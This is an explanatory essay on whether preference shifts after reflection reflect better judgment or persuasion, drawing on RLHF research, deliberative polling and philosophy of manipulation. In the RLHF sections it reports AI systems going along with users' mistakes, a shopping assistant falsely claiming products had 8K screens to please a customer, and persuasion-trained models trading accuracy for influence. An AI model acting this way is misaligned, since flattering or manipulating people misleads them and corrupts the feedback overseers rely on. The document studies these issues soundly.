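# Telling improved judgment apart from persuasion when reflection changes preferences

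## How reflection changes a stated preference, and why the cause matters

People often change their answer to a question after they have thought about it, read arguments or talked it over. The later answer may be better, but the change may also come from a persuasive speaker, fatigue or a wish to please whoever is asking. Philosophers who appeal to considered judgments, political scientists who poll citizens after a debate, and companies that train AI systems on human choices all need some way to tell whether a changed answer is an improvement.

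Suppose a company pays a woman to compare a chatbot's answers. The question is whether a hospital with one kidney to transplant should give it to the patient who has waited longest or to a younger patient who would gain more years of life. She picks answer A, which favours the patient who has waited longest. She then spends ten minutes considering arguments on the subject, sees the same two answers again, and picks answer B, which favours the younger patient. Her first choice is her immediate judgment, her second is her reflective judgment, and the difference between them is the shift. A reflection procedure is whatever the company puts between the two choices, such as a delay, a reading, a debate or a guided conversation.

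She may have switched because she learned something, such as how many years each patient stood to gain. She may have misread answer A the first time and corrected the mistake. She may have heard arguments from only one side, and would have stayed with A after ten minutes with the other side's case. The chatbot may have pressed her, repeating its point until it was easier to agree. She may have guessed that the company was showing her arguments because it hoped she would change her answer, and gone along with it, an effect researchers call experimenter demand. She may have been tired and chosen the answer that took less thought. Or she might have given either answer on either occasion.

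There is some evidence for that last possibility. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small check in which ten people compared pairs of AI answers twice, three days apart. They favoured the same answer both times in only 68.0% of 75 comparisons. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) gave more than 400 people choices much like the kidney case over several sessions, repeating some cases each time. On average, people changed their answer to a repeated case 6–20% of the time, and more often when many considerations conflicted. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, add that some raters have no opinion and answer only because the form requires it, while others form a preference on the spot from whatever stands out to them. If the woman had never thought about kidneys before, her answer of A may not have reflected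 any real preference.

Asking her why she chose B may not reveal the cause, because people are often wrong about the reasons for their own choices. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people picked the better of two AI responses and then explained their choice. On four trials per person, the explanation page secretly showed the response they had rejected. Participants missed 91% of these swaps, and some defended the rejected response in detail. One praised its "specific and accurate information" although it contained factual errors. A fluent reason for choosing B is therefore weak evidence that the reason produced the choice.

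A longer record of choices doesn't settle the matter either. Many of the participants Keswani and colleagues followed relied on fewer features of the patients as the sessions went on. Fatigue could explain this, but so could views that matured as participants worked out which features count.

### What an AI system learns from the second answer

The company wants the woman's choice as training material. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual method, raters compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a reward model, a program that gives every answer a score. They then adjust the chatbot so that it produces answers with high scores. The standard way of fitting the scores, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that

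P(rater prefers B to A) = σ(r(B) − r(A)),

where r is the score and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half. Fitting means moving the scores until these probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible. The record contains "B" and no cause. If pressure produced the B, the scores of answers like B rise just as they would if a good argument had produced it.

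A cause that changes raters' choices at random usually does less damage than one that pushes them in one direction. Suppose that 60 raters in 100 would choose A on their own judgment. If inattention flips one choice in ten at random, 58 choose A, which still leads, and a larger sample makes that lead clear. If a slanted briefing instead moves a quarter of A's supporters to B, the count becomes 45 to 55, and collecting more data only makes the company surer of the wrong ranking. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, make this point about raters under strain. Effects that scatter around a stable preference tend to average out, whereas effects that keep pushing the same way carry over into the reward. They present the idea that strain pushes raters one way as a hypothesis still to be tested, but the arithmetic holds for any cause that does.

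Training can also amplify the traits it picks up. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse an idealised version of the last step, in which training multiplies the probability of each possible answer by e^(βr), then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Here r is again the score, and β sets how strongly training favours high-scoring answers. Any trait that goes with a high enough score becomes more common. The researchers studied agreement with a user's mistake. For each prompt that contained a mistake, they generated 64 answers that went along with it and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. As the researchers had a chatbot draft more answers to each prompt and kept only the highest-scoring one, agreement became more frequent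 on those prompts and less frequent on the others.

There is some reason for companies to wait for people to reflect instead of collecting snap judgments. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) faults RLHF for gathering feedback during the interaction, which trains a model toward immediate approval. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a shopping assistant on ratings from the end of each conversation, in experiments that mostly used a second language model as the customer. Satisfaction rose while the real value of the purchases fell. They scored value as −1 for a purchase that failed the customer's requirement, 0 for no purchase, and the lowest suitable price divided by the price paid for a suitable purchase. One assistant assured a customer who needed an 8K screen that two products had one, when neither did. When the simulated customer rated the assistant only after seeing how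 the purchase turned out, satisfaction and real value rose together.

Unlike those customers, the woman with the kidney question has seen only arguments, not an outcome. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested something close to rewarding the shift itself. They used 56,283 conversations to build a reward model that predicted how far each reply would move a person's belief, and at every turn they sent the highest-scoring of at least twelve candidate replies. Applied to two open-source models, this raised the persuasive effect by 2.32 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. The false claims do not seem to explain the added persuasion, since explicitly instructing a model to fabricate information brought no significant gain. Inaccuracy looks more like a by-product, which rewarding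 belief change did nothing to discourage.

### Finding out what a procedure did

Most of the evidence on reflection comes from asking people the same question before and after an intervention. This design measures a shift in their answers but cannot by itself show what caused it. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked 1,173 Americans to rate a policy, such as police use of live facial recognition, on a seven-point scale. Some participants then spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked them about their reasoning without taking a side, and 30.1% of them changed their score when they rated the policy again. So did 23.0% of those who reflected alone in writing, and 17.4% of a control group that spent the seven minutes on an irrelevant video. The chatbot's own contribution is the excess over the control group, about 12.7 percentage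 points.

The subtraction is fair because the researchers assigned participants to groups at random. If participants had chosen their own groups, the people most ready to reconsider might have picked the chatbot, and the comparison would have measured their readiness. With random assignment, the groups differ only by luck and by what the researchers did to them. A difference is statistically significant when luck alone would rarely produce one so large. A good control activity also resembles the real one in everything except the feature under study. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) studied ten-minute conversations about policy with AI models, and its control group chatted with the same models about travel.

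Researchers report the size of an effect in two main ways. The first is in percentage points, which are differences on a scale from 0 to 100 and are easy to confuse with per cent. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a basic instruction to persuade moved opinion by 8.34 points relative to the control group, and an instruction to use facts and evidence moved it by 10.60. The second effect is about 2.3 points larger, or 27% larger, and the percentage sounds far more impressive although both figures are correct. For scales without a natural unit, researchers use Cohen's d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around their average. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, participants later discussed the policy in groups of three, and the discussions of those who had talked to the chatbot scored higher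 for quality (d = 0.31). Of these groups, 61.8% scored above the median control group, compared with the 50% expected if there were no effect.

Random assignment can show that seven minutes with a chatbot changed people's views, but not which part of the conversation changed them or whether the new views were better. Li and colleagues decline to treat belief change as good or bad in itself, and allow that it could come from weighing other perspectives or from steering by the AI. They take some comfort from finding that the total change after the discussions was about the same in all three conditions. That is a reasonable hint, though equal amounts of change can have different causes.

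The best-known reflection procedure is the deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin devised in 1988. Organisers survey a random sample of the public and send the participants balanced briefing materials. The participants then meet, usually for a weekend, to talk in small groups with trained moderators and question experts who disagree. At the end they answer the original questions again. The Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, the Stanford organisers' own account, counts more than 150 such polls in over 50 countries and jurisdictions. The shifts can be large. In South Korea in 2011, support for continuing humanitarian aid to the North regardless of the nuclear issue rose from 43% to 78%. The organisers regard such changes as representing the conclusions the public would reach if it were better informed and more engaged. They may be right, but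 they assume that the shift is an improvement, and the tables accompanying the claim compare answers before and after without showing a control group.

Some deliberative polls have a control group. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, by Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, analyses America in One Room, a 2019 event at which more than 500 registered voters discussed five national issues over a long weekend. A further 844 voters stayed at home and answered the same questions, and Stanford News (2021) reports that their opinions changed little. The passage of time and the news therefore cannot explain much of the change in the participants' opinions. Self-selection might explain some of it. According to Participedia, an online archive of public participation exercises, the organisers divided voters at random, but 2,741 people in the group due for invitation completed the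 first questionnaire, and the 526 delegates came from those willing to attend. People willing to spend a weekend discussing politics may differ from other voters in how readily they change their minds.

### How much a test can tell

An experiment can establish that a procedure caused a shift in preference. Judging whether the shift was an improvement also requires testing for some feature of the changed answer, or of how it came about, that should be present if judgment improved. The weakness of nearly every proposed test is that a judgment can pass it without having improved.

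How serious the weakness is depends on a ratio, the test's diagnostic value:

diagnostic value = P(test passed given improved judgment) ÷ P(test passed given mere influence).

"Improved judgment" means a shift toward the truth, or toward what the person would hold under better conditions for judging. "Mere influence" means any other shift, whether from pressure, fatigue or chance. By Bayes' rule, once a shift passes the test, the odds that it is an improvement equal the odds before the test multiplied by the test's diagnostic value.

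Suppose a shift in preference is equally likely to be improved judgment or mere influence, and that 80% of improved judgments pass a test while 60% of merely influenced ones do. A pass then moves the odds of improvement from even to only 4 to 3, the ratio of the two pass rates. In a batch of 200 shifts, half of them improvements, 140 would pass and 60 of those would be mere influence, so a pass raises the probability of improvement from 50% to about 57%. A failure would be more informative, because 20 improved judgments and 40 merely influenced ones would fail, which gives odds of 1 to 2. The strength of a pass depends on the ratio of the two pass rates, so a test that few improved judgments pass can still be a strong one. If 20% of improved judgments pass and only 2% of the rest do, a single pass moves even odds to 10 to 1.

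Researchers and philosophers have proposed several ways to tell improved judgment from persuasion. One can check whether the new judgment lasts, whether it withstands counter-arguments, whether people who started far apart end up closer together, whether those who changed had learned something, and whether they endorse the way they were changed. One can also test whether the procedure leads toward true conclusions more readily than false ones and whether it works on questions whose answers are already known, or compare the shifts it produces with those from a process people already trust, such as a deliberative poll.

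## What could make a changed preference a better one

Each of these tests is meant to detect improvement, so it depends on some idea of what an improvement is. Sometimes the idea is simple. If the woman judging the kidney case had the wrong figure for the years each patient stood to gain, and her preference rested on that mistake, it should change when she learns the right figure. But she may know all the figures and still be unsure whether years of life matter more than years of waiting. Philosophers have offered two main accounts of what a better answer would be then. A number of psychologists and economists doubt that people have a settled preference for either account to describe.

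### The fully informed adviser

On the full-information account, what is good for a person is what she would want if she knew all the relevant facts and made no errors of reasoning. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, traces the idea to John Stuart Mill, who held that if someone fully acquainted with two options prefers one of them, moral considerations aside, that one does more for her well-being. Its later defenders include Richard Brandt and Peter Railton. Railton asked what a person's fully informed self would want her actual, uninformed self to want. Someone who knew everything would not need a second medical opinion, for example, but she might well want her uninformed self to get one. Michael Smith gave a similar account of reasons for action, on which a person has most reason to do what her informed and fully rational self would advise.

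The argument for the account runs roughly as follows.

1. What is good for a person depends on her own desires.
2. Her actual desires can miss what is good for her, because she is ignorant or has reasoned badly.
3. Giving her the facts and removing the errors corrects these failures without replacing her values with someone else's.
4. So what is good for her is what she would want for herself once she had the facts and made no errors.

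If this is right, a changed preference is better when it is closer to what the informed adviser would recommend. Sobel supports the second premise with the examples of a woman who longs to marry her high-school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible, and a person who has no desire for pineapple only because he has never tasted it. He writes about well-being but thinks his defence extends to reasons for action. The kidney question needs that extension because the woman in it isn't choosing for herself.

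David Enoch objects to combining the first premise with the third. People check the batteries in a watch because there is a correct time for it to show. If the reading on the watch made it that time, checking the batteries would be pointless. Similarly, Enoch argues, informing someone's desires makes sense if they track a value that exists independently of them, which the first premise denies. Sobel replies with the example of a careful test to find which ice cream a person likes best. The organisers ask her to cleanse her palate, and they vary the order of the flavours, so that she responds to the ice cream and not to traces of toothpaste. They need no prior view about which flavour she ought to prefer. Sobel thinks information likewise ensures that a person's desire is for the option as it really is.

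The reply works well for information but gives less support to the other qualities philosophers often give the adviser. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, asks why the adviser should have a vivid imagination or unusual empathy, and why she should decide when calm rather than when emotions are high. Facts about the options don't settle these questions, and someone who insists on empathy has already built a value into the procedure.

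### Whether one adviser could know it all

Connie Rosati raised two further difficulties in 1995, both set out in a review of her paper (Norlin 1995). One concerns the adviser's authority. The adviser must be able to empathize with friends to know what it is like for them to have their faults pointed out. Suppose the actual person lacks this capacity and enjoys being blunt. Rosati doubts that the wishes of a more sensitive version of this person give them any reason to change, any more than someone who hates chocolate should order chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-loving self would. Norlin regards it as an empirical question whether ordinary people would care what their advisers wanted.

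Rosati also objected that the account identifies a person with her current motives, and so cannot address the question of what kind of person to become. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a person's ideals for herself are among her motives. That seems right for a blunt woman who wishes she were kinder, since her wish already gives her a reason to listen to the sensitive adviser. Without that wish, she may still have no reason to listen.

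Rosati's second difficulty is more serious. A person can compare licorice ice cream with peach without her tastes changing, but it takes a certain sort of character to appreciate from the inside either a life of close attention to other people or a life of thick-skinned indifference. An adviser who could fully appreciate both would have to change character so completely that no stable person would be left to prefer one of them. David Velleman had argued that the problem arises even with a single fact, since a statistic and a photograph can represent it equally accurately but move the same person differently. Sobel himself, in an earlier paper from 1994, asked how the adviser would acquire all this experience. If she lives the lives one after another, the early ones affect how she experiences the later ones. If she forgets each life before starting the next, she must somehow recover all of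 them at the end and weigh them together.

Norlin answers that Rosati has shown only that the adviser is hard to imagine, not that she is impossible. He also suggests a weaker standard, under which the adviser knows everything the actual person is capable of knowing. Rosati herself speaks favourably of a person who is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. The weaker standard suits a reflection procedure much better, since no briefing will make anyone omniscient. However, many different states then qualify as well informed, and they may support different answers. Another reply replaces the single adviser with several, each acquainted with one kind of life, who vote or bargain over the advice. The result then depends on the rules they use, which somebody has to choose.

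### Choosing how to idealise

Carlsmith's essay is about choosing what full information should include. He considers an altruist who learns that a certain novel regularly turns its readers into egoists and would do the same to him. The novel contains no falsehoods or logical errors. Before reading it, he would call the change brainwashing, and afterwards he would call it insight. If full information includes the novel, his adviser is an egoist. If it doesn't, we need a reason why he may skip an accurate book.

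One way to fix the procedure without consulting the person is to require knowledge of every fact. Carlsmith points out that a being who knew every fact would need something like a brain the size of a galaxy. Such a being might urge him to fill the world with intricate patterns of light instead of happy puppies, for reasons no human could follow. The extra facts would also not settle conflicts between values. Another way is to let the person pick the procedure she now trusts. But she may be as torn about procedures as she is about kidneys, and this approach leaves no room for her to be wrong about which one to trust. Asking which procedure she would choose once idealised is circular. It is also a very weak test, because a procedure that turned her into a fanatic could easily make her approve of it too.

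Carlsmith still allows that some changes are better than others. His possible idealised selves might disagree about a great deal and still agree that he shouldn't devote his life to eating bricks. Where they disagree, he thinks he has to decide which of them to listen to, and that by deciding he partly makes his values instead of discovering them. The full-information account can therefore often show that a preference is mistaken, but it may give no way to tell which of several informed preferences is best.

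### Fitting principles to cases

Under John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, a changed preference is better if it belongs to a set of the person's own views that fit together after she has adjusted them. She starts with general principles and judgments about particular cases. Where they clash, she may revise a principle because it implies something intolerable about a case, or give up a judgment because a principle that conflicts with it is too convincing. She reaches equilibrium when nothing more needs adjusting.

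Carlsmith gives an example of three inconsistent beliefs. A man believes that he may not let a child drown in front of him to save an expensive suit. He also believes that he may buy such a suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child, and that the two cases do not differ in any way that matters morally. Reflective equilibrium requires him to give up at least one of these beliefs, but dropping any one would restore consistency. He must decide for himself how much weight to give a simple principle and how much to give a strong reaction to a case.

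Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, asked 596 Cornell students to choose between hypothetical retirement investments. Some pairs of questions presented the same gamble in two ways, once as a series of risks and once with the overall odds worked out. The researchers then showed participants their conflicting choices and asked whether it made sense to choose differently. Participants could change one choice, both or neither. Among the 237 who returned for a second session some weeks later, inconsistent choices fell from 22.4% of the possible cases to 8.4%, and circular rankings, in which a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, fell from 38.1% to 5.3%.

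Benjamin and colleagues assume that reconsidered choices are closer to what a person would choose with full deliberation and no errors, so they too draw on the full-information account. One concern is experimenter demand, since showing people an inconsistency hints that they ought to fix it. To check for this, the researchers also invited people to reconsider pairs that were already consistent. Participants revised only 1.9% of these, compared with 46.0% of the inconsistent pairs. So the invitation alone did not make people change their answers, though the hint that an inconsistency should be fixed still may have. The estimates were noisy but showed no overall shift in the group's willingness to take risks, which is some reassurance that the procedure wasn't steering everyone the same way.

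Coherence alone is a weak standard, however. Carlsmith notes that someone could have perfectly coherent values and aim to maximize suffering. Defenders of reflective equilibrium can reply that nobody starts with such values, and that a person who begins with ordinary reactions to cruelty is unlikely to reason all of them away. This reply works only if the starting judgments are mostly sound, which coherence cannot establish.

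### Preferences made while being asked

Both accounts start from attitudes that the person already has. But the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic argued that people often form their preferences on the spot, as some raters of AI answers seem to do. In their best-known result, people chose the safer of two bets and then put a higher price on the riskier one. If they had a stable preference, they should have favored the same bet both times.

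In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) use evidence of this sort to criticize economists who try to recover people's "true" preferences. In one experiment they describe, students who had been given a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it, while students offered a choice between the mug and money valued it at $3.12. Both groups could leave with either the mug or money. In another, workers chose a snack to be delivered a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungrier, picked unhealthy snacks more often, whatever time of day the snack was due to arrive. It is hard to find a good reason for either difference, but that doesn't settle whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

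Economists who want to correct such choices usually ask what the person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. This standard is close to the philosophers' ideal adviser. Infante and colleagues object that it treats each human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and that nobody has explained how that agent is supposed to reason. Their example is Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria, depending on which is nearer the front of the counter. They compare him with SuperReasoner, who has the same feelings but no limits of attention, knowledge, reasoning or willpower. SuperReasoner knows exactly what fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but no known calculation turns those facts into a single ranking. If reasoning leaves the matter open, he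 still feels drawn to whichever is at the front, and he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking it.

If a truly rational person had to rank every pair of options, SuperReasoner would have to invent a ranking wherever his reasons didn't settle one, and we would learn nothing about Joe from it. If reasons don't settle the question about kidneys either, the woman's ideal adviser could know every medical fact and every argument about fairness and still have no preference to report. The company would then be wrong to think that ten minutes of reflection had brought it closer to what she really wanted.

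In *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, Beck (2023) defends the economists by separating two kinds of rationality. Correcting preferences can appeal to structural rationality, a standard of consistency among a person's attitudes, without assuming a hidden agent who reasons perfectly. Daniel Hausman, whom Benjamin and colleagues cite, similarly holds that a corrected preference is an account of what matters most to someone, and that she can accept or dispute it. These replies remove the need for a hidden agent. They are less successful against SuperReasoner, because a rule that a mug should have one price doesn't determine what that price should be.

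The sceptics' case has limits. Infante and colleagues accept that a household makes a mistake if it buys the same electricity at a higher price, because the ranking of prices doesn't depend on anyone's frame of mind. Many ordinary errors are like this. Also, a person who lacks a finished preference may still have feelings that influence the one they form. Ammann (2023), in *1. Premise one*, describes a child who finds all violence atrocious. The child may grow up to be a pacifist, or may come to think that only a state with a monopoly of force can keep violence down. The early feeling makes some adult views more likely than others but doesn't determine which one the child will adopt. Ammann counts this as a real change of values because the child's views could have developed differently.

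### The same two arguments in the opposite order

Suppose the woman starts with no leaning on the kidney question, at zero on a scale where positive numbers favour the patient who has waited longest. One argument is that a place in the queue is a kind of promise. The other is that a scarce organ should go to whoever would gain the most years of life from it. Each argument moves her four points towards its side, or only one if she already leans the other way.

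If she hears the promise argument first, she moves to +4, and the argument from years of life then brings her back to +3. In the opposite order, she goes to −4 and ends at −3, so she reaches opposite views after hearing the same arguments. Hearing both again, in either order, widens the gap by taking her from +3 to +6 or from −3 to −6.

Applying the full-information account first requires deciding whether she made an error by discounting the second argument. If she did, the adviser gives both arguments their full four points and ends at zero. Both of her changes then took her away from her starting view, which was the better-informed one. But the discount may be reasonable. Someone who has accepted that a queue is a promise has reason to think that a larger benefit to another patient doesn't release the hospital from it. Someone who has accepted that organs exist to save years of life has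 reason to treat time spent waiting as a tie-breaker. In that case the woman has two fully informed selves who disagree, and the account provides no way to choose between them without a reason to prefer one order of the arguments.

Reflective equilibrium allows both results. Each final view fits her principles, so each improves on indecision even though they are opposites. A defender could ask her to consider that the other order would have led her to the opposite view. That may shake her confidence, but she will judge this new fact from the view she already holds. Infante and colleagues would see no puzzle, because she had no preference at the start and the procedure helped to make one. Carlsmith would let her decide which of the two selves to trust.

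If a company showed both sides in the same order to every rater like her, it would record unanimous support for whichever side came first. If it randomized the order for each rater, it would record an even split, and the reward model would score the two answers equally. Randomizing stops the company from influencing which side wins, but it doesn't make the raters better judges.

### Truer, more coherent, or more one's own

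Much of the disagreement comes from using "better" in three senses. A preference can be truer, meaning it rests on fewer false beliefs or, if there are moral truths, agrees with more of them. It can be more coherent with the rest of what the person thinks. Or it can be more her own, meaning it expresses values she would stand by after understanding the options and how she came to her view. Manipulation may fail to make a preference better in this last sense even when it leads her to a true answer.

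Carlsmith's example of the man with the suit shows that a change can improve someone's views in some of these ways while making them worse in another. Suppose that distance makes no moral difference. The man then starts with two true beliefs, about the drowning child and about the lack of any difference, and one false belief, that he may buy the suit. Giving up the false belief would make him consistent and correct. But in Carlsmith's example he would instead give up the belief that the cases are alike. Suppose too that he would stand by this after long thought, because he cares more about people near him than about treating everyone the same. His views would then be more coherent and more his own, but he would have two false beliefs instead of one.

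Coherence and ownership can conflict as well. The students in the retirement experiment became more consistent on nearly every rule that Benjamin and colleagues tested. The exception was the rule that a choice shouldn't depend on things that could have happened but didn't. Students broke this rule no less often after repeatedly reconsidering their choices over two sessions. They may have kept making the same mistake, or they may have cared about what might have been and seen no reason to stop just because a theory of choice rules it out.

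## What separates manipulation from persuasion by reasons

Whether a preference is a person's own depends partly on how she came to hold it. If the chatbot moved the woman to answer B by giving her a reason she could weigh, B may well be her view. If it misled her or wore her down, the company learns little from B about what she values. Influence that works by trickery, pressure or concealment, instead of by reasons the person could assess, is usually called manipulation. This definition lists methods because philosophers have not agreed on what those methods have in common.

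The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts the leading accounts of manipulation into three groups. It illustrates them with Irving, who has failed to argue Tonya out of a plan and might instead exaggerate the plan's drawbacks, make her feel guilty about it, nag her, or threaten to sulk. Most people would call all of these tactics manipulation, but each account has difficulty explaining why some of them are.

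### Bypassing reason, trickery and pressure

On one account, manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning. A subliminal message to drink Coke would do this if such messages worked as well as people imagine. Irving's tactics don't, because Tonya still thinks about what to do. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defend a looser account of manipulation as hidden influence, which the person isn't aware of and couldn't easily notice. This covers misdirection but not a teenager nagging a parent for a phone, because the teenager hides neither the nagging nor the aim. Counting any non-rational influence as manipulation would be too broad, because it would include dressing up for a job interview.

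Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, argues that someone can manipulate people using only good reasons. In his example, a candidate named Green cares only about cutting greenhouse gases, which most voters oppose. She adopts whatever other policies are popular, argues for them well, wins, and then pursues the environmental policies her voters didn't want. Gorin adds that the popular policies might also be right, in which case the voters reasoned correctly to a correct conclusion. A defender of the hidden-influence view can reply that Green concealed her purpose. That reply seems right about Green, but it doesn't help with the teenager's case.

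The philosopher Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulation is a kind of trickery. The manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something less relevant to the choice. In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago gives Othello false beliefs about his wife and makes him jealous without cause. Guilt trips also fit this account, provided the guilt is undeserved. Nagging is again the counterexample, since a parent who buys the phone to get some peace need not believe or feel anything inappropriate.

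Philosophers who favour this account also disagree about whose ideals matter. Noggle's 1996 version uses the manipulator's own, so an honest adviser who passes on a mistake is not a manipulator. Gorin objects that some manipulators want the other person to get things right. He imagines a doctor who words the odds of a treatment to lead a severely depressed patient to the decision that the patient's own considered judgment supports. The doctor doesn't think the decision falls short of any ideal, yet Gorin regards this as manipulation, though he doesn't think it is wrong. If the standard is instead what is true or appropriate, the honest but mistaken adviser looks more like a manipulator, which is hard to accept.

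A third group of accounts treats manipulation as pressure that stops short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a patient who isn't convinced that he needs a drug but takes it because his doctor will be upset if he refuses. These accounts fit nagging and sulking but not pure misdirection, since Iago misleads Othello without penalizing him for disbelief. Most philosophers who write about pressure claim only that some manipulation works this way.

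Defining manipulation as trickery or pressure covers the cases but doesn't explain why one word applies to both. Noggle's more recent answer, from 2025, is that both work by inducing a mistake. Trickery produces a faulty belief, emotion or other mental state, and pressure gets a person to act against her own better judgment. The part about pressure is open to doubt, because Faden's patient might reasonably decide that staying on good terms with his doctor is worth taking the drug. He would then be making no mistake, though the doctor still seems to have manipulated him. But Noggle's account does bring out an important point about surveys, which is that a person's recorded answer can change when her judgment hasn't. If the woman picks B only to stop the chatbot from repeating itself, she may still think A is the better answer.

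### When the influence comes from an AI system

Philosophers developed these accounts for people, who have intentions. Suppose an algorithm tests notifications and page layouts and keeps the ones that increase sales. It could settle on designs we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them deliberately. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) raises the same problem about chatbots that mislead someone when no identifiable human intention explains it. One response is to drop the requirement of intent. Another, from Michael Klenk, is to require only that the manipulator disregard whether the method of influence reveals reasons to the other person. A chatbot trained purely to change people's answers would meet that condition.

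*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes four features that a definition of manipulation might include: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. It doesn't settle on a single definition.

An AI system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases its reward in training. Researchers can look for such an incentive by drawing a diagram of what affects what and checking for a path that runs from the system's action, through the person's state of mind, to the reward. Hackenburg and colleagues created this path deliberately when they built a reward model that scored replies by how far each would move a person's belief. Incentive is often the easiest feature for a developer to check, because it can be found in the training set-up. But finding an incentive doesn't show that the system acts on it. A language model may also have picked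 up manipulative habits by imitating its training text, without being rewarded for them.

Carroll and colleagues attribute intent to a system if it can be understood as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective, which they say implies nothing about whether it has a mind. On one definition they discuss, a system intends an action if it performed the action, had an alternative, and the action served its goals at least as well as the alternative would have, according to its own model of the world. The last condition is hard to check in a language model because its model of the world is not written down anywhere. A more practical approach is to change the situation so that the system's usual tactic stops working. If the system then finds another way to move the person, planning becomes a more plausible explanation than accident.

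Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her. Researchers can ask her, but she may not understand how the system works, and asking whether a chatbot influenced her may encourage her to say yes. Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. In their view, someone who knows about the influence and agrees to it has been persuaded, and someone who knows and doesn't agree has been coerced. This seems to overlook guilt trips, which people often recognise and give in to although nobody forces them. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) treats covertness as a good proxy for manipulation, but one that fails in cases like guilt trips.

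Harm is the hardest to observe. Carroll and colleagues cite a definition on which an action harms a person if she would have been better off overall without it. Researchers can't observe what would have happened without the action, so they have to estimate how people would have changed anyway. For a system that recommends posts, they must decide whether "without it" means random posts, a competitor's recommendations or no platform. Even with a randomised control group, they have to make a value judgment to decide whether the change left people worse off, and on political questions people will disagree about that judgment.

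### Legitimate and permissible changes

Ammann suggests judging the process by which values change instead of the values that result. On this view, a change is more legitimate the more the person directs it herself and the more freely she can slow, stop or redirect it. Three people who come to love jazz illustrate the difference. Daniel suspects that he is missing something and goes to concerts for weeks until he learns to enjoy them. He could have stopped at any point. Elsa joins a cult that worships jazz and uses drugs and psychological coercion to make its members love it, which takes away most of her freedom to change course. Finley had no view about jazz until a recommendation algorithm showed him a stream of videos. His case is in between, because nobody forced him to watch but the platform chose the videos for its own commercial reasons.

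This criterion is useful when there are no known correct answers to check against, because it doesn't require deciding whether loving jazz is good. But it has exceptions. For example, a man with an addiction might ask a clinic not to let him leave for a month, even if he begs to. He can't change course during that month, but he chose the restriction and may be grateful for it. Ammann presents the criterion as a starting point and expects cases from parenting and education to complicate it.

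Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, distinguish preference change in general from permissible preference change and from preference manipulation. They base the distinction on people's preferences about how their preferences form, which they call preference-change preferences. The woman might be happy to change her mind because of an argument but unhappy to learn that she changed it because of the order of two arguments. Drawing on work about autonomy, they reject methods that operate unconsciously, because a person influenced this way cannot understand why she has the resulting preference. They accept learning and deliberately shaping one's own character, but offer no formal test for the cases in between.

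Even a clear rule would be hard to apply from usage data alone. As Ashton and Franklin point out in *The Problem of Behaviour and Preference Manipulation in AI Systems* (2022), a system that learns from its users over many rounds may come to predict them better because it has learned what they like, because they have learned something themselves, or because it has taught them to behave in ways that suit its objective.

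### Good methods, bad results, and the reverse

A good process doesn't guarantee a good result. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) separates the harm done by the process of persuasion from the harm done by its outcome. In its example, good reasons persuade someone to feed a child a nutritious meal, but the person has no way of knowing that the child may be allergic to one of the ingredients. Gorin gives the opposite case, in which a liar prepares for an outrageous lie by being scrupulously honest beforehand. The table adds an example of each of the more familiar kinds.

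| | The person ends up closer to the truth | The person ends up further from the truth |
|---|---|---|
| **Persuasion by reasons** | A doctor shows the woman that she has the wrong figure for the years each patient would gain, and she corrects it. | A sincere friend convinces a father that a nutritious meal will be good for his child. Neither knows that the child is allergic to it. |
| **Manipulation** | A liar spends two months giving a man sound arguments and true information to win his trust, then has to leave the country before telling the lie. | Iago uses a handkerchief to convince Othello that his faithful wife has betrayed him. |

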